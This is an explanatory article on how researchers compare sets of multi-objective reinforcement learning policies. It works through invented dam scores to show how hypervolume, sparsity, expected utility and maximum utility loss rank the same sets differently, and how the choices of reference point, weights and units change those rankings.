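# Hypervolume, expected utility and welfare metrics for sets of multi-objective policies

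## What is a policy set, and why is it hard to say which of two sets is better?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. Ordinarily, it receives one number after each action, the reward, and learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that makes the total reward as large as possible on average. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent has several conflicting goals. The reward is then a list of numbers, one per goal, and usually no single policy is best on all of them. Many methods therefore return a policy set, a collection of policies with different trade-offs from which someone chooses later.

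Comparing two methods then means comparing two sets, which researchers mostly do by reducing each set to a single number. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible outcomes a set covers. Expected utility measures how well the set serves a randomly drawn user. Welfare indices measure how large and how equal the outcomes are. Hypervolume and expected utility are currently the most widely used. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, uses them as its primary metrics. The three kinds of metric can rank the same sets differently.

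### A dam with two objectives

A dam has to supply water to people downstream without flooding people upstream. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) works through a small version of this problem, in which the agent decides at each time step how much water to release. On average, less water flows in than people demand. A full reservoir protects best against a future shortage but is also the most likely to overflow.

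Suppose each year of operation earns one score for water supply and one for flood safety, and higher is better for both. The numbers from here on are invented. A policy's *value vector* lists its expected return on each objective. A return is the sum of rewards over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less. If wet and dry years are equally likely, a policy that earns 12 for supply in wet years, 8 for supply in dry years, and 1 for flood safety every year has the value vector (10, 1).

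One value vector *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, (6, 6) dominates (5, 5), but neither (8, 4) nor (4, 8) dominates the other. The *Pareto front* is the set of attainable value vectors that no attainable value vector dominates. If the attainable value vectors for the dam are (10, 1), (8, 4), (6, 6), (5, 5), (4, 8) and (1, 10), the Pareto front contains all of them except (5, 5).

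Choosing a policy from the front requires a *utility function*, a rule that turns a value vector into one number for how much a user likes it. The simplest kind is linear. The user gives each objective a positive weight, the weights add up to 1, and the utility is the weighted sum. A user who puts 0.9 on supply and 0.1 on flood safety gets 9.1 from (10, 1) and 7.6 from (8, 4). Linear utility fits best where the objectives have prices. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a mine that yields several minerals, where the weights are the day's market prices.

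If all users are linear, a method can return fewer policies than the whole front. A *convex coverage set* is a set of policies that contains a best choice for every linear user. For the dam, (10, 1), (8, 4), (4, 8) and (1, 10) suffice. The compromise (6, 6) is a best choice only for a user with exactly equal weights, and that user also gets 6 from (8, 4) and from (4, 8), so removing it leaves no linear user worse off. A slightly worse compromise, say (5.5, 5.5), would still lie on the Pareto front, since nothing dominates it, but no linear user would pick it. Some real users would pick such a compromise. In the mining example of Roijers and colleagues, the owner prefers a site with both minerals, perhaps to satisfy clients with different interests, even though that site holds too little of each to be the most valuable at any prices. Such an owner has a non-linear utility function, even if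 nobody has written it down.

### Two orders of averaging

With a non-linear utility, the result can change depending on whether we average before or after applying the utility. For example, a policy might deliver (8, 4) in half of all years and (4, 8) in the other half, and a user's utility might be the smaller of the two numbers. Averaging first gives the value vector (6, 6) and a utility of 6. Applying the utility first gives 4 every year, so the average is also 4. The first approach, *scalarised expected returns* (SER), takes the utility of the expected returns. The second, *expected scalarised returns* (ESR), takes the expected utility of the returns of single runs.

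The choice between scalarised expected returns (SER) and expected scalarised returns (ESR) depends on whether the user cares about average results over many runs or the result of each run. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter. If the employer is relaxed about starting times, early days make up for late ones and SER applies. If every late arrival brings a fine, each journey has to succeed on its own and ESR applies. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) adds that the distinction is important when the utility expresses risk, fairness or saturation over complete outcomes. The two criteria coincide for linear utility because, as *AETDICE* (2026) notes, a linear function commutes with the expectation.

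A policy that delivers a steady (5, 5) every year is Pareto-dominated by the swinging policy, whose value vector is (6, 6). But the user who judges each year by its worse number prefers the steady policy, which gives them 5 instead of 4. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2022), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, conclude that expected value vectors are fundamentally incompatible with ESR, and they compare the whole distributions of returns instead. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) likewise ties the Pareto front to SER, while the set of policies that are best for some user with linear utility remains a valid solution under both criteria. Comparing policy sets by their value vectors therefore assumes SER, unless the users' utility functions are linear.

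### Why a method returns a set at all

If somebody could write down the right utility function beforehand, one policy would be enough. Engineers often proceed as if they could. For a reservoir, they set a large penalty for floods and a smaller one for unmet demand, train the agent, look at what it does, and adjust the penalties until the behaviour is acceptable. Hayes and colleagues object that this is a half-blind search, which can stop arbitrarily far from the best available policy. They also object that engineers are left to guess at trade-offs that someone else, such as a government, should make.

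Sometimes the utility function exists but nobody knows it at training time. Roijers and colleagues describe a public transport system that must trade travel time against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes daily. Replanning the whole network each morning may be infeasible. Planners can instead compute a set once that contains a best policy for every possible price, then choose from it each day based on the current price.

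In other cases, nobody can ever state the function. For example, a new train line may spoil a view, which is hard to weigh against other objectives, and the decision may fall to a committee whose members want different things. People find it easier to choose among actual alternatives than to weigh hypothetical trade-offs, so the method produces a set of policies and people choose from it, leaving the function implicit in their choice. People also change their minds, and an agent that has stored a set of policies can switch between them without retraining.

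*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) models four dams on the Nile, whose releases the agent sets every month for 20 years. The four objectives are the irrigation deficits of Egypt and of Sudan, the water level at Egypt's High Aswan Dam, and Ethiopia's hydropower. The three countries have disputed this water for years, and no engineer could plausibly supply weights for these objectives. The tested methods returned sets averaging between 9 and 327 policies, and nobody can rank sets of that size in four dimensions by looking at them.

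### When one set dominates another

Pareto dominance extends from single value vectors to sets. One set dominates another if, for every value vector in the second, the first has one that is at least as good on every objective, and the reverse is not true. Thus {(8, 4), (4, 8)} dominates {(7, 4), (4, 8)}. It also dominates {(8, 4)}, because it includes (8, 4) and adds (4, 8), which is better on the second objective. *Multi-objective optimisation via the R2 utilities* (Tu, Kantas and colleagues, 2023) describes this geometrically. If we shade every point that is no better on any objective than some member of a set, the dominating set's shaded region contains the other's.

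When one set dominates another, any user whose utility never falls when an objective improves does at least as well with the dominating set. But set dominance is only a partial order, so it leaves many pairs of sets unranked because neither dominates the other.

Three small sets make this concrete. Three methods have trained on the same dam and returned

- A = {(10, 1), (1, 10)}, two specialists,
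- B = {(6, 6)}, a single compromise,
- C = {(8, 4), (4, 8)}, two policies that each lean one way.

The five value vectors, sorted by supply score, have supply scores of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 1 and flood-safety scores of 1, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Any vector that is better than another on one objective is worse on the other, so no vector dominates another. No set can therefore cover any vector from a different set, and none of the sets A, B and C dominates another.

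The check counts only the policies on the list. If the operator may toss a coin each year between the two policies in C, the average outcome is (6, 6), and C then covers B as well. This is a gain for C under SER, but it may be no gain under ESR, for example for the user who looks at the worse number in each year. A dam operator also has a practical reason to avoid policies that involve chance. Hayes and colleagues rule out any random policy that might drain the reservoir onto a town, however good its other outcomes are.

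Unranked pairs become more common as objectives are added. If two value vectors have independent random scores, the chance that one dominates the other is one half with two objectives and one eighth with four, the number in the Nile model. Li, López-Ibáñez and Yao (2023), in *Multi-Objective Archiving*, write that two sets are incomparable if neither of two vectors, one from each set, dominates the other, which is too strong. The vectors (4, 8) and (7, 3) are such a pair, but C still dominates the set {(7, 3)} because (8, 4) dominates (7, 3). Still, with many objectives and large sets, dominance alone will seldom settle a comparison.

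### What a single score adds

Users have no such difficulty with A, B and C. Each of them takes the best policy a set offers and compares the results.

| User | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight 0.9 on supply | **9.1** | 6 | 7.6 |
| Linear, weight 0.55 on supply | 5.95 | 6 | **6.2** |
| Smaller of the two numbers counts | 1 | **6** | 4 |

The three users have three different favourites, and none of them is mistaken. A metric that gives every set one number must still rank A, B and C or score them as equal. Dominance does not supply that ranking, so it has to come from a view about which users matter and what they want. *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers* (Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues, 2003) noted early on that anything more precise than dominance is "inevitably based on certain assumptions about the decision maker's preferences".

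They also proved that no score computed for each set separately, nor any finite combination of such scores, can determine in every case whether one set dominates another. Most scores in use can show at best that the higher-scoring set is not the worse one, and the two may still be incomparable. So even if method X scores 48 and method Y scores 36, many users may be better off with Y.

We can still require that a metric never rank a dominated set above the set that dominates it, a property called Pareto compliance. This property doesn't help rank A, B and C, because none of them dominates another.

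### Axiomatic and utility-based metrics

Hayes and colleagues divide the available metrics into two kinds. *Axiomatic* metrics are based on the assumption that the ideal answer is the true Pareto front (or its counterpart for users with linear utility functions), and they measure how close a set comes to it in coverage, spread or distance. Hypervolume is the best known of these. *Utility-based* metrics measure what users would get from the set. Examples are expected utility and maximum utility loss, which is the most utility that any user loses by choosing from this set instead of the best available one.

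This distinction follows an older one about what a method should look for. Roijers and colleagues explain that the axiomatic approach assumes the Pareto front is the solution, while the utility-based approach derives the solution set from what is known about the users and which policies they would accept. If users have linear utility functions, a convex coverage set is enough. If we know only that users prefer more of each objective to less, and stochastic policies are not allowed, the solution is again the Pareto front, but it is derived rather than assumed. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the utility-based approach the more prevalent one.

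Hayes and colleagues recommend utility-based metrics, arguing that a gain in hypervolume does not correspond to any benefit a user would recognise. But computing expected utility requires specifying the utility functions and how common each kind of user is. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* objects that this only works if the utility functions can be written down and are known in advance. For the Nile, a set of policies was needed because that knowledge was missing.

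The objection is fair, but it supports the axiomatic side less than it seems to. Hypervolume also has to rank A, B and C, so it too favours some users over others, and Tu and colleagues show that it can be written as an average over users of a particular kind. Expected utility differs mainly in making its assumption explicit, so that a reader can dispute it. Welfare indices only partly fit this scheme because they build in a view about equality between the objectives, which makes most sense when each objective represents a different person or group.

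Because of these assumptions, each metric ranks a different one of the three dam sets first. Hypervolume measured from (0, 0) is highest for C, expected utility over evenly spread linear weights is highest for A, and Sen welfare, which reduces a policy's total return for inequality, is highest for B.

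## How is hypervolume computed, and what does it reward?

Hypervolume is measured from a *reference point*, a poor outcome that every policy of interest should beat on every objective. For each value vector in the set, we draw the box that stretches from the reference point to that vector. The hypervolume is the volume that all the boxes fill together, counting overlaps once. For a policy set S, a reference point r and d objectives, the formula is

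HV(S, r) = volume of the union, over all v in S, of [r₁, v₁] × [r₂, v₂] × … × [r_d, v_d]

A value vector that falls below the reference point on any objective has no box and adds nothing.

With two objectives, the boxes are rectangles and the volume is an area. Each of the two specialists in A covers a rectangle of area 10, measured from (0, 0). The rectangles share a square of area 1, so A scores 10 + 10 − 1 = 19. B scores 6 × 6 = 36. The two policies in C cover 32 each and share 16, so C scores 32 + 32 − 16 = 48. Hypervolume therefore ranks C first, B second and A last.

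A does badly because each area is the product of two scores, so it is small if either score is small. A single policy with 12 points to divide between supply and flood safety covers an area of 36 at (6, 6), 32 at (8, 4) and only 20 at (10, 2). *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) describes this bias towards central regions. C still beats B because its two policies cover areas that (6, 6) does not.

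Zitzler and Thiele introduced hypervolume in 1998 to compare evolutionary algorithms, which improve a population of candidate solutions by variation and selection. Wessing, Naujoks and colleagues note in *Hypervolume* that they called it "the size of the space covered". The earliest use in reinforcement learning that Hayes and colleagues list is a 2011 paper by Vamplew and colleagues. That paper is also the source of several standard test problems with known Pareto fronts, where the hypervolume of the front is the highest score any method can reach.

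### Why a dominating set always scores higher

Hypervolume is popular in large part because it is strictly Pareto compliant, meaning that a set that dominates another gets a strictly higher score. In *Optimal Scalarizations for Sublinear Hypervolume Regret*, Zhang gives this as the reason the metric became a "gold standard".

*Feedback Control for Multi-Objective Graph Self-Supervision* (2026) gives a short proof that a single policy has a larger hypervolume than any policy it dominates. The hypervolume of one policy is the product of its distances from the reference point, one distance per objective. Each of the dominating policy's distances is at least as large as the other policy's, and at least one is larger. Since all the distances are positive, their product is larger too.

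The same idea works for sets. The region under the dominating set contains the region under the other set. The dominating set also has at least one value vector that the other set does not cover. A small box just below that vector is also outside the other set's region, and this box has positive volume.

Both arguments fail when a distance is zero. With the reference point at (1, 1), the specialist (10, 1) and the policy (9, 1) both have rectangles of zero height, so both score 0 even though (10, 1) dominates (9, 1). Tu and colleagues therefore state the property only for sets whose value vectors all exceed the reference point on every objective. Without that condition, a dominated set still never has a higher hypervolume than the set that dominates it, but the two may tie.

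Few other metrics have this property. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) stated that only hypervolume and metrics based on it were strictly compliant. *R2 v2* (2024) has since proposed another compliant metric for problems with two objectives. Compliance also means that no set can score higher than the complete Pareto front. It does not determine the order of A, B and C, which depends on the reference point.

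### Moving the reference point

Hayes and colleagues note that researchers may choose the reference point arbitrarily. Suppose we move it from (0, 0) to (−R, −R), where R is zero or more. The scores become

- A: R² + 20R + 19
- B: R² + 12R + 36
- C: R² + 16R + 48

A overtakes B at R = 2.125 and C at R = 7.25. After that the order is A, C, B, even though A ranked last with the reference point at (0, 0). If we instead move the reference point towards the policies, B ranks first beyond (3, 3).

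| Reference point | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3.5, 3.5) | 0 | **6.25** | 4.25 | B, C, A |
| (0, 0) | 19 | 36 | **48** | C, B, A |
| (−5, −5) | 144 | 121 | **153** | C, A, B |
| (−10, −10) | **319** | 256 | 308 | A, C, B |

Each of the three sets can therefore come first, although no policy has changed.

The formulas show why a distant reference point favours specialists. The coefficient of R is the set's best supply score plus its best flood-safety score, which is 20 for A, 12 for B and 16 for C. When R is large, this sum determines the ranking. A then ranks first even though none of its policies is good at both objectives, because the two best scores can come from different policies. With more objectives, the ranking likewise depends on the sum of the best scores on each objective.

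Removing (10, 1) from A reduces its hypervolume by 9 × (1 + R), which grows without limit as the reference point moves away. Adding the compromise (6, 6) to A increases its hypervolume by 5 × 5 = 25, whether R is 0 or 1,000. More generally, *R2-based Hypervolume Contribution Approximation* (2018) describes how policies on the boundary of the front contribute nothing if the reference point is the *nadir point*, which combines the worst scores on the front for each objective. Their contributions grow as the reference point moves further away.

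*R2 v2* describes a dilemma in choosing the reference point. A point far enough away to include every feasible solution biases the score towards the edges of the front, while one close to the nadir point excludes any solutions that lie outside it. Hypervolume can therefore favour either the centre or the extremes, depending on the reference point, which explains why people have criticised it for both.

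A common compromise is to place the reference point slightly beyond the nadir point. For maximisation, *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) sets each coordinate to the lowest score among the non-dominated solutions on that objective, minus a tenth of the range. If the true front is unknown, researchers often pool the solutions of all the methods they are comparing. For the dam, the scores on each objective run from 1 to 10, so the reference point is (0.1, 0.1) and the order is C, B, A.

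Under this rule, the ranking of two methods can depend on which other methods are compared. Suppose a fourth method returns a single policy, (11, −14). It has the highest supply score, so nothing dominates it and it enters the pool. The rule now puts the reference point at (0, −16.4). A scores 183, C 179.2, B 134.4 and the fourth method 26.4. Adding the lowest-scoring method has moved A ahead of C.

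*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* found a different problem with the rule. When methods differ greatly in quality, the weaker ones can fall entirely outside the reference point and score zero, so the study used random sampling to set the point instead. Other researchers borrow their reference points. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), for example, took them from a discussion on a software library's GitHub page. Sharing a reference point makes scores comparable between papers, but the point may not suit the problem.

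### Changing the units

If we multiply all scores on one objective, and the reference point's value on that objective, by the same positive constant, every box grows or shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of policy sets stays the same. Guerreiro and colleagues count this among the advantages of hypervolume, since objectives such as water levels and electricity output have no common unit.

The reference point has to be rescaled with the scores, though. With the reference point at (−5, −5), C has a hypervolume of 153 and A has 144. Suppose an engineer reports supply in units ten times as large, so that every supply score falls to a tenth. If the engineer also changes the reference point to (−0.5, −5), all hypervolumes fall to a tenth and C still leads. If the engineer leaves it at (−5, −5), A leads by 81.9 to 73.8, because that point is equivalent to (−50, −5) in the old units.

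Guerreiro and colleagues call hypervolume independent of scaling, while de las Heras Molins and colleagues warn that normalisation can have a large impact on it. These claims are compatible because normalisation can change the reference point. Researchers often rescale returns to a standard range before measuring hypervolume. If they then use a fixed reference point in the new units, they have in effect chosen a new reference point in the old units.

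### The cost of exact computation

With two objectives, we sort the policies from highest to lowest supply score and add up the new area each one contributes. In C, (8, 4) contributes 32 and (4, 8) adds a 4-by-4 square of area 16, for a total of 48. The running time for n policies grows in proportion to n log n, only slightly faster than n.

With more objectives, many algorithms cut the region into slices along one objective. The base of each slice has one objective fewer, so the algorithm computes the base's hypervolume and multiplies it by the slice's thickness. Guerreiro and colleagues note that each extra objective typically multiplies the running time of this approach by about n. The web page *Hypervolume Indicator* lists a faster, specialised algorithm that takes n log n time for three objectives and another that takes n² time for four.

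No exact algorithm for hypervolume is likely to stay fast as the number of objectives grows. *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point* (Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen, 2013) reports a proof that, unless P = NP, the running time of any exact algorithm must grow faster than every polynomial in the number of objectives. Guerreiro and colleagues call the computation time the metric's main drawback. It is most serious for methods that compute hypervolume repeatedly during training, and less so for a researcher who only wants to compare a few finished sets.

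The alternative is a *Monte Carlo* estimate. We scatter random points over a box that encloses all the policies, find the share that some policy in the set covers, and multiply it by the volume of the box. For the dam, the square from (0, 0) to (10, 10) has an area of 100, and C covers 48% of it. With 10,000 random points, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.5, which is easily small enough to distinguish 48 from 36.

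Estimating a single policy's contribution to the hypervolume can be harder. *R2-based Hypervolume Contribution Approximation* compared three estimation methods on sets with five objectives. The Monte Carlo method was the most accurate when the reference point was the nadir point, but its accuracy fell sharply as the reference point moved away from the nadir.

### Objections and a defence

The main objection of Hayes and colleagues is that a gain in hypervolume means little to a user. The dam example illustrates this, since C's score of 48 is measured in supply points multiplied by flood-safety points. Hypervolume is even harder to interpret with many objectives. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its own method, D³PO, with earlier ones on Building-9d, a test problem with nine objectives. D³PO scores 7.77 × 10³¹, which is 22% more than the 6.38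 × 10³¹ of the runner-up, C-MORL. But a single policy's volume is the product of nine distances from the reference point, so increasing each distance by just 2.2% would raise that volume by the same 22%.

Friedrich and colleagues compare hypervolume with the *approximation ratio*, which is easier to interpret. It is the smallest factor by which we would have to multiply the policies' scores for the set to cover the whole Pareto front. In their example, three policies lie on a straight front from (1, 2) to (2, 1). The set has a hypervolume of 1.865, measured from (0.5, 0.25), and an approximation ratio of 1.25. A user can conclude from the ratio that for any trade-off on the front, some policy in the set would match or beat it if that policy's scores were multiplied by 1.25, but can't conclude anything comparable from the hypervolume.

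Another objection is that one extreme policy can raise the score a lot even if no user wants it, while a useful policy close to existing ones adds little. With the reference point at (−10, −10), adding the specialist (10, 1) to C raises its score by 22, while adding the compromise (6, 6) raises it by only 4. Yet the user who judges a policy by the smaller of its two values gains 2 points from the compromise and nothing from the specialist. With the reference point at (0, 0), the specialist adds only 2 and the compromise still adds 4, so the objection is strongest when the reference point is far away.

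Hypervolume also rewards policies that no user with a linear utility function would choose. For instance, adding the compromise (5.5, 5.5) to C raises its hypervolume by 2.25. Hayes and colleagues conclude that hypervolume does not apply when the utility function is known to be linear. This seems right, since a convex coverage set is enough in that case.

If users may have non-linear utility functions, the same feature becomes an advantage. The user whose utility is the smaller of the two values gets 4 from C and 5.5 once the compromise is added. An average over linear users would not reflect this gain. Policies such as (5.5, 5.5) lie where the Pareto front bends inwards, and Zhang points out that weighted sums cannot find these parts of a front with any weights.

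There is also some evidence that sets with a high hypervolume represent the front well. Friedrich and colleagues studied sets of a fixed size that must include both ends of a two-objective front. They proved that the set with the largest hypervolume also has the best possible approximation ratio on straight fronts and on a family of fronts that bend inwards, where a user with linear utility would only ever need the two ends. The result does not extend to every shape of front, and in practice the choice of reference point may exclude the ends.

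The other main defence of hypervolume is that it requires no model of the user beyond the assumption that more of each objective is better, which is attractive in cases like the Nile dams. But the choice of reference point reintroduces assumptions about users, because moving it changes the utilities of the users over whom hypervolume implicitly averages. Wessing and colleagues also list weighted versions that count some regions of the objective space more than others to reflect a user's preferences.

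The defence is most convincing when the reference point corresponds to a real threshold in the problem. If a regulator rejects any dam policy below a certain level of supply or flood safety, those two levels are a natural reference point, and policies that fall below either one should add nothing to the hypervolume. Without such a threshold, a lead that disappears when the reference point moves slightly reflects the choice of point more than the quality of the methods.

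### Sparsity

Hypervolume does not show directly whether a set has gaps, so many papers report *sparsity* beside it. To compute it, we sort the set's scores on each objective, square the gaps between neighbouring scores, add up the squares over all objectives, and divide by the number of policies minus one. For a set S of n policies, where sⱼ(i) is the i-th score in the sorted list for objective j,

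SP(S) = 1/(n − 1) × Σⱼ Σᵢ (sⱼ(i + 1) − sⱼ(i))²

Lower sparsity counts as better because policies that lie close together give a user finer choices. A has one gap of 9 on each objective, so its sparsity is 81 + 81 = 162. C has gaps of 4 and a sparsity of 32.

Sparsity can reveal gaps between policies that hypervolume misses. In *PA2D-MORL*, Hu and Luo (2024) tested several methods on simulated robots that have to move fast while saving energy. On the humanoid robot, an older method, MOEA/D, had a slightly higher average hypervolume than PGMORL (46.35 million against 44.75 million), a difference well within the variation between runs. But MOEA/D's sparsity was about eleven times as high, which suggests large gaps between its policies.

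A poor set can also have low sparsity. If a method collapses and produces nearly the same policy for every trade-off, its policies are very close together. The set {(8, 4), (7.9, 4.1)} has a sparsity of 0.02, far better than the 32 of C, although it offers hardly any choice. With a single policy, as in B, there are no gaps and the formula divides zero by zero. Software may report this as 0, which looks like a perfect score.

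In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, three earlier methods had a sparsity of 0 on a two-objective humanoid task, which the paper interprets as collapse to a single policy. Their hypervolumes were less than half that of D³PO, whose sparsity was about 30. On the four-legged Ant robot, D³PO had more than twice the hypervolume of any other method but a worse sparsity than two of them. The paper explains that D³PO's policies reached further and so lay further apart.

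Sparsity can even get worse when a set gets better. The set {(8, 4), (6, 6)} has a sparsity of 8. If we add (1, 10), the new set dominates the old one and no user loses anything, but the sparsity rises to 24.5. Sparsity is therefore not Pareto-compliant. It is also sensitive to units, because multiplying all supply scores by ten makes the squared supply gaps a hundred times larger, so they far outweigh those for flood safety. De las Heras Molins and colleagues add that sparsity can mislead when the sets differ in size.

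Lower sparsity is not obviously better. Hayes and colleagues argue that, of two sets with equal hypervolume, we should prefer the one whose value vectors are further apart because it gives users more variety. Yet they also present sparsity, which improves as policies move closer together. A good set spans a wide range and has no large gaps, but sparsity measures only the gaps, so it is informative mainly when two sets span similar ranges. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *LEMUR*, for a simulated lunar lander. Their method and its rival had almost the same hypervolume, about 11,000, and sparsities of 3.1 and 4.1. But this difference in sparsity was smaller than the variation between runs of their own method.

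## How is expected utility computed, and what does it reward?

Expected utility measures how good a policy each user can find in a set, whereas hypervolume and sparsity describe where the set's policies lie. In *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015) argued for judging methods by what users gain. They objected that researchers had mostly compared methods on a few limited test problems, with metrics that do not directly express this gain. They proposed one metric for the average user and another for the user who loses most.

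The metric for the average user is the *expected utility metric* (EUM). For a policy set S, it is

EUM(S) = average over users u of [the largest u(v) among all v in S]

Here u is a user's utility function and v is a value vector. Each user takes the policy they like best, and we average the utilities they get. This requires a *prior*, a distribution that specifies how common each kind of user is.

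The prior usually includes only users with linear utility functions, with all weights equally likely. Hayes and colleagues use this prior in their dam example, and *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also defines expected utility using weighted sums. De las Heras Molins and colleagues explain that linear weights are popular because they are easy to implement and interpret.

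For the dam, let w be a user's weight on supply. The policy (10, 1) gives this user 10w + (1 − w) = 1 + 9w, and (1, 10) gives them 10 − 9w. Users with w above 0.5 choose (10, 1). Their weights average 0.75, so they get 1 + 9 × 0.75 = 7.75 on average. The other half choose (1, 10) and, by symmetry, also average 7.75, so A scores 7.75. The same calculation gives C a score of 4 + 4 × 0.75 = 7, and B gives every linear user 6. Expected utility ranks A first, C second and B last, whereas hypervolume measured from (0, 0) ranks A last.

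A scores higher because most of these users have lopsided weights. Users with weights between 0.4 and 0.6 prefer C but gain at most 0.5 from it, while the other four fifths prefer A and gain up to 2.

Unlike hypervolume, the result is in the same units as the users' utility. *PRISM* (2026) reports expected utility beside hypervolume for this reason.

### Averaging over a list of weights

Computing an exact average is laborious with many policies and objectives, so researchers average over a finite list of weights. *Performance indicators*, part of the documentation for the MORL-Baselines software library, describes a function that computes expected utility from such a list. The function uses weighted sums unless the researcher supplies another utility function.

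The weights may be evenly spaced or random. A short evenly spaced list gives too much influence to its two ends. With the weights 0, 0.5 and 1, A scores 8.5 instead of 7.75. With 11 weights it scores 7.95, and with 50 it scores 7.80. Random weights avoid this bias but add noise. A's true lead over C is 0.75, and an estimate from 50 random weights is typically off by about 0.1 if we score both sets with the same weights. If we draw new weights for each set, the typical error doubles.

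Errors in the value vectors can matter more. Hayes and colleagues warn that learned value vectors are estimates, and they recommend evaluating the policies separately before anyone chooses one. This is more important with expected utility because it takes a maximum, which favours policies whose estimates are too high. Suppose a method returns ten copies of B's policy (6, 6), and the estimated utility of each copy has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 7.5, so the copies would appear to beat C.

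Uniform weights also describe different populations of users as the number of objectives grows. With two objectives, almost every user puts more than half of the total weight on one of them. With four objectives, half of the users do, and with nine, only 3.5% do. A set of specialist policies that does well under uniform weights with two objectives may therefore do badly with nine. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026), which trains humanoid robots, draws its 50 weight vectors from a distribution that makes lopsided weights more common. It scores the policy that its network returns for each weight vector, rather than the best policy in the set.

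### Maximum utility loss

The other metric of Zintgraf and colleagues is *maximum utility loss* (MUL). If S* is the best available set, the formula is

MUL(S) = largest value, over users u, of [the largest u(v) in S* − the largest u(v) in S]

A lower value is better. The best available set is often unknown, so Hayes and colleagues suggest pooling the final sets from all the compared methods.

For the dam, the pool contains all five policies. With linear users, A has a maximum loss of 0.5, so if the operator chooses A, no linear user would gain more than half a point from the other sets. That loss falls on the user with equal weights, who gets 5.5 from A and could get 6 from B or C. C has a maximum loss of 2 and B of 4, both for users who care about only one objective and would get 10 from a specialist. Ranking the sets by maximum loss again gives the order A, C, B.

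Computing maximum utility loss requires a list of possible users but not how common they are. The result also depends on the reference set. Suppose a fourth method returns the single policy (8, 8). The user with equal weights could now get 8, so A's loss rises to 2.5, while C's stays at 2. Adding this method reverses the order of A and C by maximum utility loss, although their expected utilities are still 7.75 and 7.

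Hayes and colleagues note that the loss can be bounded if we know how closely a set approximates the best one and if utility does not change too abruptly. Suppose that for every value vector in the reference set, S contains one that is at most ε worse on each objective. If a user's utility falls by at most ε when no objective falls by more than ε, that user loses at most ε. With the original pool of five policies as the reference set, ε is 2 for C, 4 for B and 5 for A.

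Linear users already lose these amounts with C and B, but with A they lose only 0.5. The user who judges a policy by the smaller of its two scores loses the full 5 with A, because they get 1 from A and 6 from B. If we add this user to the list, A falls from first place to last, no matter how rare such users are. A user with a sharp threshold can lose more than ε, since a tiny shortfall may make a policy worthless to them.

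### How much the assumed users matter

Under linear utility, a user whose weight on supply is 0.5 + d gets 5.5 + 9d from A, 6 from B and 6 + 4d from C. The expected utilities therefore depend on the prior only through the average of d, and A beats C when this average exceeds 0.1.

| Distribution of the weight on supply | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0.4 and 0.6 | 5.95 | 6 | **6.2** |
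| Uniform between 0 and 1 | **7.75** | 6 | 7 |
| As in *One Policy, Many Styles*, applied to two objectives | **8.36** | 6 | 7.27 |

With weights between 0.4 and 0.6, the order is C, B, A, the same as for hypervolume measured from (0, 0). The maximum utility losses become 0 for C, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for A. If we widen the range around 0.5, A overtakes C once the range exceeds 0.3 to 0.7. Two researchers who both use expected utility but choose different weight ranges can therefore disagree about the same sets as much as if one of them had used hypervolume.

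However, B cannot rank above C under any distribution of linear users, because C gives each of them a utility of at least 6, and more than 6 unless their weights are exactly equal.

### Compromises that no weighted sum selects

If we add the policy (4, 4) to A, the new set dominates the old one, and its hypervolume measured from (0, 0) rises from 19 to 28. Its expected utility stays at 7.75 because every linear user values (4, 4) at 4 and already gets at least 5.5 from one of the specialists. But the user who judges by the smaller score now gets 4 instead of 1.

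When users have linear utility functions, expected utility is Pareto-compliant but not strictly so, because a set can tie with one it dominates. No set can score higher than a convex coverage set, even if it adds many useful compromises.

Adding a compromise policy may hardly change expected utility, even if some users with linear utility choose it. Adding (6, 6) to A raises its hypervolume from 19 to 44 but its expected utility only from 7.75 to 7.78. Only linear users with weights close to 0.5 switch to the new policy, and they gain at most 0.5, while the user who judges by the smaller score gains 5.

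Expected utility computed over users with linear utility functions gives no credit for policies in the concave regions of the Pareto front, where it bends inwards. This is the right result if all users really are linear, but it is harder to justify when researchers assume linear users only for convenience. In their dam experiment, Hayes and colleagues assume only that users prefer more of each objective to less, so they look for the whole Pareto front, but they then compute expected utility with linear users.

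### Units

Expected utility does not need a reference point (*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*), whereas hypervolume does. When users' utility functions are linear, adding a constant to all scores on an objective changes the expected utility of every set by the same amount, so the differences between sets, and therefore their ranking, stay the same.

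Multiplying one objective's scores by a positive constant can change which set has the higher expected utility. With uniform weights, the set {(4, 1)} has an expected utility of 2.5 and {(1, 3)} has 2. If we report the second objective in units a third as large, its scores triple. The sets become {(4, 3)} and {(1, 9)}, with expected utilities of 3.5 and 5, so the second set now ranks higher. The first set has the larger hypervolume, measured from (0, 0), in both cases, with 4 against 3 before the change and 12 against 9 after it.

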